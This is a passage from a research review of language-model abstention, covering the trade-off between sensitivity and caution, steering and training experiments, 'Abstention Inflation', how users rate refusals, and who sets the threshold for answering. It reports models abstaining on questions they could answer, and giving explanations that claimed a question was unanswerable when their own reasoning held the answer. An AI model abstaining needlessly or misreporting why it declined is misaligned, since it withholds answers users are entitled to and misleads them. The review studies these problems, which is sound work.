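Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. At the same coverage, the error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The new method beat TruthRL only on Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, and did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two.

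*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a more favourable result for abstention training. During reinforcement learning, abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones both rose, although accuracy rose much less. The model may still have lost some right answers to false abstention, because practice could have added more right answers than false abstention removed, and accuracy shows only the net change. Training a copy of the model in the same way, but without a reward for abstaining, would show how many right answers were lost.

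### Moving the criterion and raising sensitivity

The clearest experiments separating these two effects concern decisions to act. Dong and colleagues used a fixed rule to score how much each tool in their questions, such as a humidifier, would improve the situation. They measured sensitivity by how steeply a model's rate of "yes" answers rose with this score, and the criterion by the score at which the model answered "yes" half the time.

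Steering the models' activations towards "yes" made them more likely to act. On a separate benchmark for calling software tools, it raised the share of cases in which Mistral Small 24B called a tool from 37% to 55%, while the model's accuracy fell by about 3 points. Dong and colleagues then made the shift permanent by training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In another experiment, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

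| Model | Sensitivity: start | After imitating steered copy | After correct answers | Accuracy: start | After imitating steered copy | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 59% | 62% | 79% |

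Training the models to imitate the steered copy shifted the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity. Accuracy improved slightly because all four models had been too reluctant to act. Training on correct answers sharply raised sensitivity and also brought the criterion close to where it should be.

Imitating the steered copy also made the models readier to act on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored. The gain in sensitivity was limited to the original task. On the other benchmarks, changes in sensitivity were no larger than those from training on shuffled answers. Similarly, when An and Xu tested R-Tuning on new kinds of question, the caution carried over but much of the judgement did not.

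Successive models from the same company can also differ in sensitivity ($d'$), criterion or both. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a sound task and a version with one change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that should have made the agent hold back. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, mainly the criterion changed, as an earlier section described. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, sensitivity rose from 1.49 to 2.06 and the criterion fell from 0.85 to 0.56, so the newer model was also readier to hold back. Flash and Pro are different tiers, so the gain in sensitivity may reflect size as well as newer training.

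They also added a paragraph to the system prompt that told agents to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and not to proceed if any check failed.

| Model and prompt | Held back when it should | Held back when it should have acted | Both tasks in a pair right | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 44% | 5% | 40% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with checks | 75% | 12% | 63% | 1.90 |
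| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 43% | 8% | 37% | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with checks | 67% | 10% | 58% | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 79% | 19% | 59% | 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with checks | 93% | 41% | 51% | 1.77 |

The same paragraph helped the two models that had been too eager to act and harmed the one that hadn't been. It also raised sensitivity in Gemini and DeepSeek, but the people who wrote it knew exactly which problems the benchmark contained. With a milder sentence, written as if by someone who didn't know the test, DeepSeek's sensitivity hardly changed (1.35) and its mistaken abstentions nearly doubled.

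These results probably carry over best to underspecified questions and contradictory premises, where the model's context contains evidence that something is wrong. Among the agents' failures on problems that emerged during a task, 74% came after the problem had appeared in a tool's output. With an obscure fact, nothing in the question shows whether the model knows the answer.

Factual questions also differ because the model has to judge the reliability of an answer it produced itself. A change meant to affect only its caution can therefore affect the answer too. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, in three models answering factual questions. Changing the temperature shifted the criterion, as one might expect, but it also changed sensitivity.

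### Abstention Inflation

Some abstentions depend on how the question is presented. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave models a set of facts and a conclusion that was always either true or false. They asked the models which it was, then asked again with "Unknown" as a third option.

When "Unknown" was added as an answer option, the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and they chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On the harder of the two question sets, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell from 62% to 23%. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation.

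Replacing the "Unknown" option with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The option's position in the list also had little effect.

When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions the models had declined to answer, the models got about 66% right. Guessing between true and false would get 50% right, so if the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, abstaining had withheld answers they knew on about a third of these questions.

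The models also tended to abstain on questions they were more likely to get wrong. Judging from the published averages, they got about 91% of the remaining questions right, compared with 79% of all questions when they couldn't abstain. A 66% chance of being right justifies abstaining if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the reward for a right one. The prompt set no such penalty, so these abstentions were a waste in this test, but the same behaviour might suit one where mistakes are more serious.

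The models' explanations were less accurate than their choices. When asked why they had abstained, they answered at least 94.6% of the time that nobody could answer the question from the facts given. In about 41% of the cases, a separate classifier found the right conclusion in the model's reasoning, even though the model's final answer was "Unknown".

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. Among versions of OLMo 3 7B, adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" most in the version with supervised instruction tuning, less in the pretrained model, and least in a version trained from the pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. Instruction-tuned versions of the smaller Gemma 4 models also abstained more than pretrained ones, but the difference nearly disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suggest that training examples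 look the same whether a question has no answer or is too hard for the model, so the model learns one response to both.

On multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, the effect almost disappeared. Adding an "Unknown" option changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +0.4 points, and the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. Labelling the true-or-false options A, B and C barely changed how often the models abstained, so the lettered format doesn't explain the difference.

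One possible explanation is that in a logic problem, "Unknown" naturally means that the conclusion doesn't follow from the facts. A model that fails to find a proof might choose it for that reason, which would be a mistake in logic rather than an admission of ignorance. The results with random words are only partial evidence against this explanation, since a model could read any unexplained third option the same way.

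Models can decline questions they could answer even when given four options to choose from, as GPT-4o did with many questions in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Those questions were about obscure facts, and the prompt encouraged caution, so question difficulty and the prompt's wording probably both affect how often a model abstains.

General caution can also raise a model's score on invented terms. Jung and Gonen found that the three models that abstained most on invented terms in PhantomBench (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more often on well-known real concepts.

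### How people react to "I am unable to answer"

People dislike abstentions more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were correct, some contained deliberate errors, and some were abstentions such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

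One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. One of the groups that saw two and one of the groups that saw four also got a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5 and rated the whole system at the end.

In every group that saw abstentions, people liked correct answers best, then wrong answers, then abstentions. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had noticed some difference. Satisfaction differed by about 0.75 points between correct and wrong answers, and by about 1.9 points between answers of either kind and abstentions.

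Giving a reason for abstaining helped only when abstentions were rare. With two abstentions, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Ratings of the whole system did not differ significantly between the five groups, except that people with a strong desire for definite answers preferred the system that never abstained. These people were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

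Participants did not treat abstention as a sign that the system's other answers were more reliable, and in this experiment they were right not to. The system abstained often, but its abstentions replaced correct and wrong answers in equal numbers, so half of the answers it gave were wrong in every group. People might react differently to a system whose remaining answers were more reliable, especially if they could find that out. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions, and wrong answers had no consequences for them.

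These ratings support the earlier concern that preference training could teach a model to guess. Nahar and colleagues share this concern and advise developers not to relax an abstention policy merely because users are dissatisfied.

The experiment did not test whether abstaining drives users away. The similar overall ratings are mildly reassuring, but two to four abstentions in a session of about 17 minutes are very different from months of use. A developer worried about losing users could measure how often people return after an abstention and how often they return after discovering a wrong answer. Ratings collected right after a reply don't capture the effect of discovering a wrong answer, because most people haven't noticed the error yet.

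A developer can also make abstentions rarer by raising sensitivity, and more useful by having the model give a reason. But the reason should be true. The reasons in the experiment raised satisfaction even though they had nothing to do with what the models knew.

### Who should set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does very little harm, but a wrong drug dose may kill someone, so a developer who trains one model for both uses can't choose a single threshold that suits both. An operator, the company that builds a product on the model, usually knows what its product is for. A user knows what they will do with a particular answer, but may not know how often the model is wrong.

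The person who chooses the threshold may not be the one harmed by mistakes. An operator that earns money from longer conversations has a reason to set it too low, since wrong answers mainly harm users, while a developer that fears bad publicity has a reason to set it too high. This is a reason to let users make the model stricter than the operator's setting, and to let them ask for a guess when little is at stake.

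To give operators or users this choice, the threshold for abstaining must be adjustable after training, but training a model to abstain doesn't easily allow that. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Adding a filter to such a model can only lower coverage further, because the filter can't supply an answer when the model has abstained.

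Stating the threshold in the prompt doesn't work reliably either. Moon found that small open models barely responded to stated thresholds, and also trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model did answer more questions at lower thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions, whether it had been trained on two thresholds or four.

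A filter outside the model avoids this problem, since raising its threshold cannot increase coverage. With Moon's filter at a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the prompt instead included the threshold and an option to abstain, the same models answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. They therefore answered about a third of all questions correctly with the filter, and about 6% with the prompt.

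However, calibrating the filter requires questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. When Moon calibrated it on popular trivia and used it on questions about more obscure subjects, the filtered model answered too many, and at a threshold of 75% it scored lower than a model that never answered. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at the same threshold, the filter beat constant abstention when calibrated on 200 labelled questions, but not on 100.

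The developer could reasonably provide a measure of confidence with each answer, and the operator could calibrate that measure on its own kind of question and choose the default threshold. Zong and colleagues draw a similar distinction between monitoring one's knowledge and deciding what to do about it. The exact threshold matters less when sensitivity is high. For the model with 100 questions, all penalties between 0.43 and 9 for a wrong answer lead to the same policy.

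### A hedged guess in place of silence

The model could instead answer the 40 harder questions and say that it is unsure. This would keep the 12 right answers that it would lose by abstaining. Yona and colleagues argue for this approach and propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. They would treat an error with a suitable warning as a hypothesis that the user can check.

Yona and colleagues want a model's hedges to reflect its own state. "I'm not sure" should mean that the model might well give a different answer if asked again. A model can in principle report this even when it can't tell whether its answer is true. Current models do this poorly, and Yona and colleagues point out that if a model hedges every answer, the hedges give the user no information.

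The redefinition still leaves the 28 wrong answers. Whether showing them does harm depends on how users respond to the warning. If users give every hedged answer half as much weight, the benefit of the right answers and the harm from the wrong ones both fall by half, so guessing is still worthwhile only when $L$ is below 0.43. To change that threshold, the warning has to help users treat right and wrong guesses differently, which it can do if it leads them to check.

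Suppose checking takes enough effort that a right guess is worth only 0.5 points, but catches most mistakes, so that a wrong guess costs $0.2L$. The 40 hedged guesses are then worth

$$12 \times 0.5 - 28 \times 0.2L = 6 - 5.6L$$

points in total, which is positive when $L$ is below about 1.07. Hedging has more than doubled the cost at which a guess is still worthwhile, but if a wrong answer costs 9 points, silence is still much better. OpenAI's ranking in the first section, which places a hedged wrong answer below no answer, has the same consequence.

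Some evidence suggests that people do heed warnings. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on a model's answers. In their own experiment, people were more satisfied with replies that seemed more confident, so developers may again be tempted to leave the warning out. If a program reads the answer instead of a person, the warning may have no effect.

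Hedging also can't flag mistakes that a model makes consistently. If a model would give the same wrong date every time, an answer that faithfully reflects its state will sound confident. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only giving the model more knowledge will reduce them.

A hedged guess is usually much less useful when the question is nonsense, because there is no correct answer that abstaining would lose. If a user asks about a made-up disease, "I'm not certain, but this disease usually affects the joints" still implies that the disease exists. A guess about what the user meant is more useful, as in the earlier example of "levamisole dermatitis".
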